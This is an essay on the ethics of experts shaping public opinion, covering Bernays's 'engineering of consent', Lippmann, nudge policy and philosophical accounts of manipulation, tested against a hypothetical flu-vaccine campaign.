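# When experts may deliberately shape public opinion: persuasion, nudging, manipulation and legitimacy

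## What it means for experts to engineer public opinion

Engineering public opinion means using research on an audience to plan and bring about chosen beliefs or attitudes. A health ministry does this when it tests which wording of a leaflet leaves parents least worried about a vaccine. Political parties, charities and manufacturers do it too. The planners are usually experts, meaning people with specialised knowledge that the audience cannot easily check. Much of the practice is harmless, but it is in tension with democracy because democratic governments claim to act on citizens' opinions, which the government, or whoever can pay, has helped to shape.

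The best-known defence of the practice comes from Edward Bernays (1891–1995), an American publicist. Bernays worked for the US government's propaganda agency during the First World War and afterwards became a "counsel on public relations". He defended his profession in a 1947 essay, *The Engineering of Consent*.

Gehl and Lawson, in *Masters of Crowds*, trace the idea of engineering society to the decades around 1900, when engineers had given cities their bridges and sewers and enjoyed great prestige. Social reformers called themselves "social engineers" for their work among poor immigrants, and factory managers took the title for their studies of efficient labour. Publicists came later and could reach a whole country at once through newspapers and radio. They shared the reformers' fear of the crowd. Ivy Lee, another founder of the trade, argued in 1915 that crowds crave leadership and will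 follow bad leaders if they get no intelligent ones. When Bernays called himself an engineer, the word already suggested much of what he needed to prove, that his technique was neutral and served everyone.

### Bernays's argument

Bernays argues that every person or organisation ultimately depends on public approval, so every leader with a programme must win it. In a country with almost 1,800 daily newspapers and some 2,000 radio stations, he says, a leader can no longer do that by addressing a meeting. He also writes, without giving a source, that the average American adult has had only six years of schooling, and he argues that crises arrive faster than the public can understand them. In his view, leaders who cannot wait for that understanding must sometimes steer the public towards "socially constructive goals and values".

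Bernays argues that experts are entitled to engineer public opinion because freedom of speech and of the press have grown to include a right of persuasion. In his view, Americans reject regimentation but willingly act on suggestions, and they expect elected officials to try to win them over. This reasoning leads to his most notorious claim, that the engineering of consent is "the very essence of the democratic process".

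Bernays holds that if leaders have to persuade the public, and are entitled to, they should do it competently. He wants the engineer of consent to analyse every element of the situation before starting a campaign, as a civil engineer does before building a bridge. The planner should count the money, staff and time available, learn the subject thoroughly, fix the objectives, and study why the public acts as it does. That study should uncover subconscious as well as conscious motives, because the campaign's themes have to appeal to both. Above all, the planner must create news by staging events striking enough for the press to report.

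Bernays's earlier work for the American Tobacco Company gives an idea of what this could involve. Hylands recounts that he hired fashionable young women to smoke Lucky Strikes at New York's 1929 Easter Parade and call the cigarettes "torches of freedom". The *New York Times* reported that the women said they favoured no particular brand. Smoking among American women rose markedly in those years, but it is hard to say how much the stunt contributed.

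Bernays set limits on the engineering of consent. He wrote that it must never displace education, and that leaders who use it have a duty to bring about as full an understanding as they can. But he thought it would still be needed however good schooling became, because even a perfectly educated society would have blind spots. He also held that advisers should promote only ideas they can respect and should refuse clients they consider antisocial. He admitted that demagogues can use the same techniques just as successfully, and he wanted responsible leaders to master those techniques and outmanoeuvre them.

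### What Bernays left unproved

Some of this is hard to dispute. An agency that writes to the public without first finding out what its readers already know wastes its money and their time. But Bernays slides from claiming a right to persuade to claiming something much larger.

A right to speak protects a campaigner from being silenced, but it does not turn the approval the campaigner wins into consent. Consent carries moral weight because the people who gave it understood what was on offer and could have refused. If a leader's technicians produce approval by working on motives that the audience does not know it has, the leader can hardly cite that approval as proof of a mandate. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) states the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of this idea, that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power ought not to be produced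 by that same power. The principle applies more directly to governments than to tobacco firms, which cannot coerce anybody.

In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas argued that public relations practitioners hide a private interest behind a show of concern for the public welfare, while members of the public imagine they are forming their opinions freely. He thought the resulting agreement had little in common with the kind people reach slowly by enlightening one another.

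Bernays could have replied that other people influence everyone's opinions. Parents, teachers and preachers all shape what others believe, and nobody declares those beliefs void. That is right, so the objection has to be to how the influence works, not to influence itself. The 1947 essay offers very little on this point. Bernays tells the consent engineer to arm himself with facts and evidence, but he also recommends subconscious appeals and staged events, without suggesting that some of these methods might need more justification than others.

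His appeal to urgency applies to fewer cases than he suggests, because it covers only decisions that cannot wait. His own examples include a Red Cross fund drive and a campaign against tuberculosis that might take years, which would leave time to explain.

The comparison with building a bridge is also weak. Unlike steel, the public has its own views about the goal. A town that commissions a bridge generally agrees that it should stand up, but in politics people often disagree about the purpose itself. Whether engineering public opinion is justified therefore depends on which goals count as "socially constructive", and Bernays names only the leader and the adviser to decide this.

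Bernays's own career shows how little protection that gives. In the early 1940s he took on the United Fruit Company, Guatemala's largest landowner, as a client. *Watch Out for the Top Banana* (Tye, 2006) draws on his private papers to reconstruct the work. Bernays founded a "Middle America Information Bureau" that sent articles to newspapers across the United States, written mostly from material that United Fruit supplied. In January 1952 he took a party of publishers and editors on a two-week tour of the region. He later insisted that they had gone where they liked, but Thomas McCann, then a young publicist at the company, remembered a carefully staged visit. In March 1953 the elected government of Jacobo Árbenz took 210,000 acres of company land to redistribute to poor families. Bernays, who had been warning of communism in Guatemala for years, continued to do so, and in June 1954 a force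 that the CIA had recruited and trained overthrew Árbenz.

Bernays was one influence among several. As Tye notes, United Fruit had powerful friends in the Eisenhower administration, and plenty of politicians wanted a confrontation for their own reasons. Bernays was still defending the campaign in 1970, and in his own view he had not broken the rule about antisocial clients. That rule depends only on what the adviser himself considers antisocial, and McCann estimated that United Fruit was paying Bernays more than $100,000 a year.

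### The ally who was a critic

Bernays liked to say that Walter Lippmann had provided the theory and he himself had provided the practice. Lippmann (1889–1974), one of the most influential American journalists of the time, never gave Bernays his support. In *Liberty and the News* (1920), Lippmann described people wondering whether government by consent could survive when the manufacture of consent was "an unregulated private enterprise". In *Public Opinion* (1922), he called the publicity man a "censor and propagandist" who answers only to his employers.

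In *Semantic Tyranny*, Jansen (2013) checked every use of Lippmann in Bernays's first book, *Crystallizing Public Opinion* (1923), against the original. Bernays twice quoted Lippmann's explanation of why organisations hire press agents, and both times left out the attack on press agents that follows it. He also credited Lippmann with a sentence that Lippmann did not write. Bernays's 1947 essay does not mention Lippmann, but Jansen found the earlier misreading in several modern histories of public relations by writers who are themselves hostile to the trade.

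Lippmann differed from Bernays over press agents, but he was closer to him on the use of manipulation in emergencies. He wrote in *Public Opinion* that when quick results are imperative, manipulating the masses through symbols may be the only way to get a critical thing done. He had the military crisis of March 1918 in mind, and he warned in the same passage that leaders often imagine the necessity and manufacture the peril. Bernays built an everyday profession on roughly the same premise. Lippmann put his hopes in disinterested research bodies, as part of a view of expert rule that the philosopher John Dewey later contested.

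### From public relations to behavioural science

Bernays drew on Freud, theories of the crowd and opinion surveys, whereas the experts who advise governments today rely more on experiments about judgement and choice. Their best-known text is *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that officials can improve people's decisions by presenting choices differently. They called this approach libertarian paternalism because it leaves every option open. In 2010 the British government set up a Behavioural Insights Team, nicknamed the Nudge Unit, which ran randomised trials of, for example, the wording of tax reminders, and other governments later set up similar teams.

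Nudging resembles Bernays's method in that a planner studies the audience, picks an outcome and arranges things to produce it. But the kind of outcome is often different. Bernays wanted the public to support ideas and programmes, whereas a tax office that rewords its reminders may only want people to pay, whatever they think about tax.

Campaigners can change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that flu can kill healthy adults. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable feeling towards something, such as dread of flu or distrust of vaccines. Behaviour is what the person does. A change in one of these need not change the others. Someone may turn up for a flu injection because the appointment was already in their diary, with no change in belief or attitude. Someone else may come to believe everything in a leaflet about the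 vaccine and still not go to get it.

Some experts know the subject of a message, as a virologist knows influenza, while others know how to influence its audience, as a behavioural scientist knows which letter will bring people to a clinic. Bernays's consent engineer is the second kind, and the reference books Bernays recommends for him are mostly press, radio and congressional directories, along with the telephone book. The public has good reason to defer to the virologist on how dangerous flu is, but no similar reason to defer to the behavioural scientist, whose special knowledge is about the public itself. Neither has special authority on which risks are worth running. Trouble is likely when an agency puts the virologist's name to a message that the behavioural scientist chose for its effect.

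### Terms, and a case to try them on

These definitions are provisional. *Rational persuasion* influences people by giving them reasons and evidence to weigh. A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing material incentives much. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that, as most people understand the word, misuses a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what this misuse consists of. *Paternalism* means interfering with people without their consent for their own good. *Epistemic paternalism* means interfering with people's inquiry without their consent in order to improve their beliefs. *Legitimacy* is the standing to exercise influence, which even an effective and well-meant campaign can lack.

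Now suppose that a health agency writes to 10 million people about a flu vaccine. The agency has good evidence that the vaccine would benefit most of them, and all of them are free to refuse it. It could run the campaign in four ways:

- Version A summarises the benefits and harms of the vaccine even-handedly.
- Version B sends each person a pre-booked appointment.
- Version C shows a film that exaggerates the danger of flu.
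- Version D sets out the evidence but leaves out a report of side effects.

The agency has the same goal in every case, so anyone who accepts A but rejects C must be objecting to the means. A and D are both meant to change beliefs, and every sentence in D may be true. B is meant to change behaviour and can succeed without changing anyone's mind. C creates fear through a false belief. Scale also matters, because a version that sways only one reader in a hundred still changes what 100,000 people think or do.

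Anyone judging such a campaign should order the questions so that good results don't settle the matter too early. Bernays went wrong here because he treated a worthy goal as justification for almost everything else.

1. What kind of influence is it: rational persuasion, a nudge, manipulation, or some mixture?
2. What, if anything, is wrong with influence of that kind? The fault may be a *pro tanto* wrong, one that always counts against an act although other reasons can outweigh it.
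3. Does the good of the people on the receiving end justify it, including the good of believing what is true?
4. Is it honest, both in what the experts assert and in what they leave out?
5. Could the experts defend openly what they are doing and why? This is the *publicity test*, and the makers of versions C and D would have particular cause to worry about it.
6. Who authorised these people to influence the public on this subject?
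7. What does the campaign achieve, and at what cost? The costs include *epistemic spillover*, an unintended change in people's beliefs on one question that comes from controlling their evidence on another. A reader who finds out about the missing report in version D may stop believing the agency about other vaccines as well.

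## Is it persuasion, a nudge or manipulation?

No version of the campaign forces anyone to accept the flu vaccine, so none is coercive. That leaves rational persuasion, nudges and manipulation, of which manipulation is the hardest to define. People mostly use the word as an accusation, and an official who is told that a leaflet is manipulative will deny it. The two sides can only make progress if they agree on what would make the accusation true.

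The simplest definition of manipulation, any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, is far too broad. It would include wearing a good suit to a job interview to make an impression. The suit is poor evidence of how the applicant works, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar example. Most philosophers who have looked for a narrower definition try to define manipulation without assuming that it is wrong. This is useful for judging a public campaign, because critics and defenders can agree on what the campaign does before they argue about whether it should.

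### Hidden influence

The old and natural idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to turn into a definition. A subliminal advertisement that really could make people buy a drink without thinking about it would be a clear case, but hardly any real campaign works like that, so a definition modelled on it would leave out nearly everything people complain about. A definition that covered any influence that adds something other than reasons to a decision would include too much, such as a photograph of a diseased lung, which may be a fair warning even if it tells a smoker nothing new.

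Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation more exactly, as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by asking themselves what was affecting them. In one of their examples, a person who wants a partner to clean the house lies that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a rational decision based on a false belief. Manipulators can also exploit desires, emotions, or biases such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

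Manipulation often happens in the open, so this definition is too narrow. It does fit the popular picture of the puppeteer, and it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects cases of open manipulation from other philosophers. In one, by Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there on holiday. He uses this tactic openly, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, by Moti Gorin, somebody competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion keeps drinking in front of the colleague, offering drinks and praising drunkenness, without hiding the reason. The colleague relapses and loses the promotion.

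*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a war. The advertisement is a standard example of political manipulation, even though it was obvious that its makers wanted votes for Lyndon Johnson.

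Susser and his colleagues reply that they suspect people who guilt-trip others openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, which makes it attempted manipulation. Klenk objects that whether someone has manipulated another person then depends on how alert the victim is. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, for example, the salesman would not count as having manipulated anybody, whatever he intended.

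This definition gives odd results in a mass campaign. Some of the 10 million people who receive version C will see through the scare film and others won't, but the agency has done the same thing to all of them. Klenk also worries that officials who accept the definition will prefer to teach the public to spot tricks rather than restrain the people who use them.

### Interference with reasons, and trickery

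Perhaps a manipulator uses people's reasoning but makes it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 account by Massimo Renzo, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they fall short. Doing the right thing for the wrong reason counts as falling short, which makes the account especially useful for judging well-meaning experts. Suppose a woman of 70 has excellent reasons to have a flu injection, but has one only because the film in version C convinced her that flu kills half the people who catch it. The agency has manipulated her, even though she did what she had reason to do.

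Gorin similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, but he adds that it need not damage anyone's reasoning. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) retells Gorin's story of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. The voters respond well to their reasons, so it is hard to see how she has manipulated them in Renzo's sense, although many readers will feel that something is wrong. Gorin and Renzo also have to explain which reasons count. A man with a lifelong dread of needles may disagree with the agency about what reasons he has.

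Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards, and a manipulator tries to make someone else's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello a false belief about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done warrants.

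Noggle's idea explains why some emotional appeals are fair. A film about a real patient on a ventilator could frighten viewers badly without manipulating them, as long as their fear roughly matched the danger. Version C is manipulative because the agency makes flu look worse than it is.

Barnhill's definition also requires the shortfall to be of a kind that is typically against the person's interests, or is likely to be so in the circumstances. This probably doesn't excuse a health agency that exaggerates for viewers' own good, because exaggerated fears about illness typically harm people, even if this one leads to a useful injection.

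Philosophers also disagree about how to judge whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Some go by what the influencer thinks, and others by an objective standard. If an agency sincerely overestimates the danger of flu, its film is trickery only by the objective standard. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines that Othello's wife really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain that Iago had manipulated him into it. This is a problem for the objective standard, but less of one for Noggle, since Iago was still trying to give Othello a belief that Iago himself thought was false.

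### Pressure and mistakes

Nagging can work without trickery, as when a child begs for an ice cream until a parent gives in. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed this kind of influence between persuasion and coercion. They describe a doctor who makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, but it would have been awkward. A health agency would do something similar if it warned people that their doctor would personally hear of every refusal.

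Pressure cannot be the whole of manipulation, because a manipulator can misdirect people without pressuring them. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure is easy, but it does not explain what the two have in common.

In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Pressure makes them act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. The worn-down parent, for example, still thinks the ice cream is a bad idea. The doctor's patient is a harder case for Noggle, because the patient may sensibly decide that the doctor's goodwill is worth a course of tablets. The patient has then been pressured without making a mistake.

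### Carelessness, or no strict definition

Klenk argues that someone manipulates you if they try to make you do, think or feel something by a certain method, and do not care whether that method reveals to you any reasons you have for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but later changed the term to indifference because manipulators often plan with great care. He compares it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, where speakers do not care whether what they say is true.

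By this definition, Gorin's politician is a manipulator. Many parents of small children are too, and so are nudge designers who want what is best for people but do not care whether their method shows people why it is best. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

On Klenk's account, anyone who shapes opinion by choosing the most effective message may be manipulating people, even if the message is true and relevant. Suppose the health agency tests twenty letters and sends the one that brings in the most patients. It has manipulated its readers if it would have sent any other letter that worked better. It could avoid this by first discarding every letter that fails to inform and testing only the rest. The account may still be too broad. The applicant's interview suit seems to count as manipulation, and Klenk admits that he has not yet found a way to keep the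 definition from covering too many AI systems.

Other philosophers doubt that a strict definition is possible. In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, Cohen (2025) says the field lacks a broad theory of manipulation and proposes that it is a cluster concept, meaning that its instances resemble one another in various ways without all sharing any one set of features. The guiding image is operating a person like a machine, and an influence comes closer to this the more it exploits psychological weaknesses, for example, the less transparent it is, or the further it departs from what people expect in the situation. Cohen counts much harmless behaviour as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes better, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad.

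A single counterexample cannot refute a view like this. But the view does little to help officials decide where to stop, because two officials might agree about every feature of a letter and still disagree about whether it is manipulative.

Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted a complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This is good advice for public campaigns, because an agency can check whether its film overstates the death rate but can only argue about whether the film is manipulative.

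### Where nudges fall

The word "nudge" covers things that work in very different ways. A text message about tomorrow's appointment, or a label showing how much sugar is in a drink, gives people a fact they can use. Susser and his colleagues do not regard nutrition labels as manipulative. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulating its customers, because it relies on a bias they are unaware of, though the benefits might justify it. Labels are not automatically innocent either, because somebody chooses what goes on them. A label that lists only nutrients may shift shoppers' attention from taste to health.

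Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that merely giving people information is not nudging. For Parmer, a nudge is a feature of a situation that enables people to decide by a heuristic, a rule of thumb that takes only a few considerations into account. A default, the option that takes effect if people do nothing, enables the rule "if you don't know enough to make an informed choice, do nothing". People who think they know enough may decide differently, so a default does not necessarily nudge everyone who encounters it.

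The pre-booked appointment in version B is a default, and it could raise attendance in several ways. It saves people a phone call and may remind them of something they already meant to do. They may also take it as a sign that the agency recommends the vaccine, or they may attend because they never got round to cancelling. Only this last effect, which relies on inertia, looks much like manipulation, and an agency that measures only attendance will not know how much of the increase comes from it.

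Framing is harder to classify. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation. A surgeon can truthfully describe this as "90% survival" or "10% fatality", and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival figure. A surgeon who thinks the operation is best therefore has a motive to say "90% survival". The surgeon doesn't lie or apply pressure, and the patient can work out the other figure. But the wording may change the decision without the patient noticing, which is why Susser and his colleagues list framing among the manipulator's tools. On Noggle's 1996 account, the framing is manipulative if it leads the patient to give the risk of death too little attention.

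Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon cannot avoid framing the risk, since even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with an analogy. A man travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, surgeons cannot avoid framing, but that does not by itself entitle them to choose the frame that gets the answer they want. Giving both figures at least lets the patient see that they describe the same risk.

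### Can a nudge inform?

Some philosophers think this discussion underrates nudges. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues that a well-designed nudge presents reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. He therefore rejects the assumption, which he finds among both supporters and opponents of nudging, that nudges bypass reasoning. Parmer is sympathetic but thinks the argument has a gap. A tobacco advertisement can make people notice that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say the mechanism has misfired, but Parmer replies that we need to know much more about these mechanisms before we can tell when they are misfiring.

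Parmer's own, more modest defence is that deciding by a rule of thumb can be good reasoning if the rule suits the situation, since people rarely have the time or memory to weigh every consideration. It makes sense to stick with a default that an expert has chosen as a recommendation, but not to vote for the first name on the ballot paper, because the order has nothing to do with the candidates' merits. People must also remain able to drop the rule. Believing experts is generally a good rule, but a viewer who hears an expert deny on television that smoking causes lung cancer should drop it if they suspect a cigarette company is paying the expert.

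By this standard, someone who keeps the appointment in version B may be reasoning well. But Parmer also warns that if people sensibly treat defaults as advice, a designer can exploit their good sense for the designer's own purposes, as an agency would if it booked people in mainly to use up surplus vaccine.

In *Nudging as informing* (conference paper 2025, journal article 2026), Hurshman defends some medical nudges because they can make a patient's decision better informed. Patients depend on doctors to pick out what matters in their situation and help them understand it, and a nudge can do this by drawing attention to something the patient ought to consider. One of Parmer's cases shows how this might work. A surgeon wants to remove a growth from a patient's throat and expects the patient to give too much weight to the feeding tube and the painful recovery. The surgeon explains both fully,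 but says that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, instead of saying that one in five still has it. If the surgeon has judged the patient correctly, this wording corrects for the excess weight the patient would give to the tube and the recovery.

This defence has limits. Both wordings describe the same risk, so if patients choose differently, they must either detect advice in the wording or have their attention or feelings shifted by it. If it is advice, the surgeon could say "I recommend the operation", and the patient could ask why. If it is a shift in attention or feeling, the surgeon has decided how much the bad outcome should matter to this patient, which medical training does not settle. A parent of small children, for example, may have good reason to dwell on a 10% risk of death.

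A public agency is also worse placed than a surgeon to choose a frame, because it has never met the 10 million people it writes to and cannot know which of them worry too much about side effects and which worry too little. A frame that corrects one reader's mistake will therefore make another reader's mistake worse.

Medical ethicists disagree about how serious this is. Simkulet, in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, argues that doctors who nudge their patients cannot obtain informed consent from them. *Truthful nudging*, a reply, concedes that overzealous nudging can become bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but denies that all nudging is like that. Chwang (2015) argues that framing effects do not usually invalidate consent but do so in medicine. That might leave some room for clever framing in a recycling campaign, but less in a vaccine letter, which asks someone to make a medical decision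 without a doctor there to question.

The claim that a nudge informs people is most convincing when its designer could state the information outright and the recipient would agree that it was relevant. An appointment that the agency openly offers as its recommendation meets this condition. The surgeon's phrase "90% survival" meets it only if the surgeon would also be willing to say, "I think you are worrying too much about the risk of dying."

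### A test for political communication

Politicians have little time and constantly appeal to emotion, so nearly all of them would fail a standard of calm and complete deliberation. The political theorist Keith Dowding instead asked what would be enough to make an attempt at persuasion free of manipulation, and he later returned to the question with a co-author, Oprea. Put simply, persuaders pass Dowding and Oprea's test if they appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they share.

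Noggle sets out the original conditions of Dowding's test. The speaker and listener must accept a claim for the same reasons. The speaker must want both of them to find the truth or reach agreement, and must be willing to change their mind. If the speaker appeals to fear, the fear must be genuine, and the speaker and audience must fear the same thing. A politician who fears immigration because immigrants might one day vote for the other party fails the test by telling voters to fear crime. Noggle notes that it would be implausible to call Churchill's wartime speeches manipulative just because they stirred emotions, and the test allows such speeches.

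Dowding designed these conditions for democratic debate, and they fit a mass mailing badly because an agency can hardly reconsider its views with each of 10 million readers. The looser version he developed with Oprea requires communicators to intend to be truthful and to give the relevant information. They must also themselves regard what they offer as a good reason for the claim, even if other reasons outweigh it in their own case. For example, a nurse who cannot have the vaccine because of an allergy can still honestly recommend it to others.

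A fanatical campaigner might sincerely believe that this winter's flu will kill half the town, and spread his terror with a film he thinks is accurate. He passes the looser test because he accepts his reasons and shares the fear. He would probably fail Dowding's original version if no evidence could change his mind. He seems dangerously wrong rather than manipulative, but his case shows that a campaign can pass the looser test and still spread falsehoods. If someone else deliberately gave him the false figures, that person is the manipulator.

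An expert who simplifies raises the opposite problem. Suppose a virologist has read forty trials and tells the public only that the vaccine roughly halves their chance of catching flu. The original condition looks too demanding if read strictly, because the public will not believe the claim on the virologist's full grounds. The looser version gives a better answer, because the virologist thinks that halving the risk is a good reason to be vaccinated and has left out nothing that would change most people's decision. Calling the vaccine "completely safe" while knowing of rare side effects is different, because the virologist does not believe it. Experts can check a summary by asking whether they would accept a similar summary from a specialist in another field when deciding for their own child.

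The test has a practical weakness that Noggle identifies in accounts of this type. Dozens of people may work on a single political advertisement, and it is unclear whose beliefs count. In the flu campaign, the virologist may believe every word of a letter while the behavioural scientist who chose the wording thinks its main argument is weak and likes it only because it tests well. At least the official who approves the letter and any expert whose name appears on it should have to pass the test, because otherwise an agency could always find one sincere person to sign.

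### Three versions of the flu campaign

The table applies these accounts to versions A, B and C, on the assumption that the letter in B gives only a time, a place and a phone number for cancelling, and that the agency knows the film in C is exaggerated.

| Is it manipulation? | A: balanced evidence | B: pre-booked appointment | C: exaggerated fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Perhaps: people see the booking but may not notice its pull | Yes, for viewers who miss the exaggeration |
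| Interference with reasons | No | Only if the agency wants inertia to replace thought | Yes, even for viewers who benefit |
| Trickery | No | No, if people understand that they can cancel | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No, if cancelling is easy | Not clearly: the agency attaches no cost to refusing |
| Induced mistake | No | Only if people attend against their own better judgement | Yes |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | Only if the agency chose it purely because it worked | Yes, if the agency cared only about attendance | Yes |
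| Cluster concept | Very unlike a typical case | A mild or borderline case | Close to a typical case |
| Dowding and Oprea's test | Passes | Does not clearly pass, because the letter gives no reasons | Fails |

The accounts agree most about version C, the film. Only the pressure account leaves much doubt that it is manipulative, and few philosophers think pressure is the only form of manipulation. Anyone who defends the film will have to argue that the manipulation was justified, which depends on what makes manipulation wrong. Version A is rational persuasion on almost any view. Klenk's account would class it as manipulation, but only if the agency would have dropped the balanced summary as soon as something else tested better.

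The disagreement is mainly over B, and most of it depends on facts that the agency controls. The agency could add a sentence explaining that it booked the appointment because it recommends the vaccine and knows people forget to arrange one, and it could let people cancel with a single text message. With those changes, B would pass Dowding and Oprea's test as long as the agency meant what it wrote, and it would be much harder to call the influence hidden. Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges partly by this kind of transparency. The appointment would still be a nudge, because it would still work on people who never read the explanation.

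## What makes manipulation wrong, and what can outweigh it?

A defender of version C, the film that exaggerates the danger of flu, could admit that it manipulates viewers and ask why that matters if it saves lives. Most philosophers would reply that the manipulation counts against the film, but they disagree about why and how heavily.

### How strong the objection is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests how strong the objection to manipulation is with the case of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to stay silent until it explodes. Honest argument has failed, so an interrogator tricks the terrorist into revealing the location. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, the interrogator should have let the bomb go off. Immanuel Kant notoriously held that lying is absolutely wrong, but few philosophers think the same of manipulation.

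If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, the lives in the city outweigh the wrong but do not remove it. The interrogator may use the trick, but should prefer an honest method if one would work. If manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, some situations completely cancel the presumption against it. In those situations, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer an honest method, even if both would work.

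Officials should care about this difference because it determines whether they have to keep looking for a better option. Marcia Baron combines the two views, and her position seems the most plausible. Some settings cancel the presumption that manipulation is wrong, such as a play that works on the audience's feelings or a feint in a football match. In other settings, manipulation is pro tanto wrong. People watching a health film have neither agreed to play a game nor hidden a bomb, so nothing cancels the presumption in their case, and the agency needs a justification strong enough to outweigh the wrong.

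In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen denies that there is any such presumption. He argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because none of the features that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He then argues that it is not even pro tanto bad, because it works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where reasoned argument would fail or backfire. In his 2025 book he suggests that manipulation seems bad only because people think of the most extreme examples.

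The usual reply is that any practice looks harmless if it is defined broadly enough. People who call an influence manipulative normally mean to criticise it, and a definition that includes every bit of tact no longer picks out what they are criticising. Cohen's argument also does little to defend version C, because the film deceives its viewers and Cohen himself lists deception among the things that can make an influence wrong.

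### Why well-meant manipulation can still be wrong

It is hardest to explain why manipulation is wrong when the manipulated person benefits. The film's false death rate frightened the 70-year-old woman into getting a worthwhile flu injection, and she is better protected than before. If she still has a legitimate complaint, a good explanation should account for it.

Harm makes manipulation worse, but it can hardly be the only thing that makes it wrong. Manipulators often do harm people, and within a relationship manipulation can lead to subordination and abuse. Yet if harm were the only thing wrong with it, nobody could object to trickery that left them better off, and showing that nudges help people would have been enough to end the argument about them.

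Sunstein's chapter *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers a subtler argument from welfare. Manipulation replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders, who probably lack important information. This is a good reason to expect well-meant manipulation to go wrong more often than the manipulators think. The argument is weak where the outsider knows more, as a virologist does about flu, but strong where the decision depends on a patient's dread of needles or on a day's wages that the patient cannot afford to lose.

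Noggle's recent theory is that manipulators work by getting people to make mistakes, which implies that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This identifies one thing wrong in the woman's case, since she now believes something false. But if she had formed the same belief by misreading a newspaper, she would not feel that anyone had violated her.

#### Autonomy

Many writers say that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their life by their own judgement. Persuasion also changes people's decisions, but Noggle points out that it brings those decisions closer to the facts and to what the person values most. Manipulation changes decisions in ways that facts and good reasons do not support.

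Some manipulation seems to protect autonomy, however. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, a woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend is supporting the woman's own decision. Even so, an honest way of helping her would have been better, which suggests that the manipulation was pro tanto wrong. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that the friend briefly reduced the woman's autonomy to protect it in the long run. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks other people may not reduce a person's autonomy now to protect it later.

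Sarah Buss made a more serious objection in 2005. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets, and depend on them to make it, so they do not take away anyone's autonomy. She adds that autonomous people would have no reason to reject all manipulation, because they would lose valuable things by doing so. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by means that count as manipulation.

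Both points have decent replies. People with false beliefs can still choose, but they are less able to get what they are choosing for, and that is a loss of autonomy. As for romance, the kinds of manipulation that an autonomous person would accept may not be wrongful. Both replies count against version C. Its viewers do make a choice, but they make it believing the disease is far deadlier than it is, and the romance example doesn't apply to a health agency.

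#### People as things to operate

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A bad reason may influence someone as well as a good one, or better. This suggests that manipulation is wrong in the way Kant described, because it treats a person as a thing to operate. But Kant had a very intellectual idea of what a person is, and someone who followed him too closely might conclude that every appeal to emotion is an insult.

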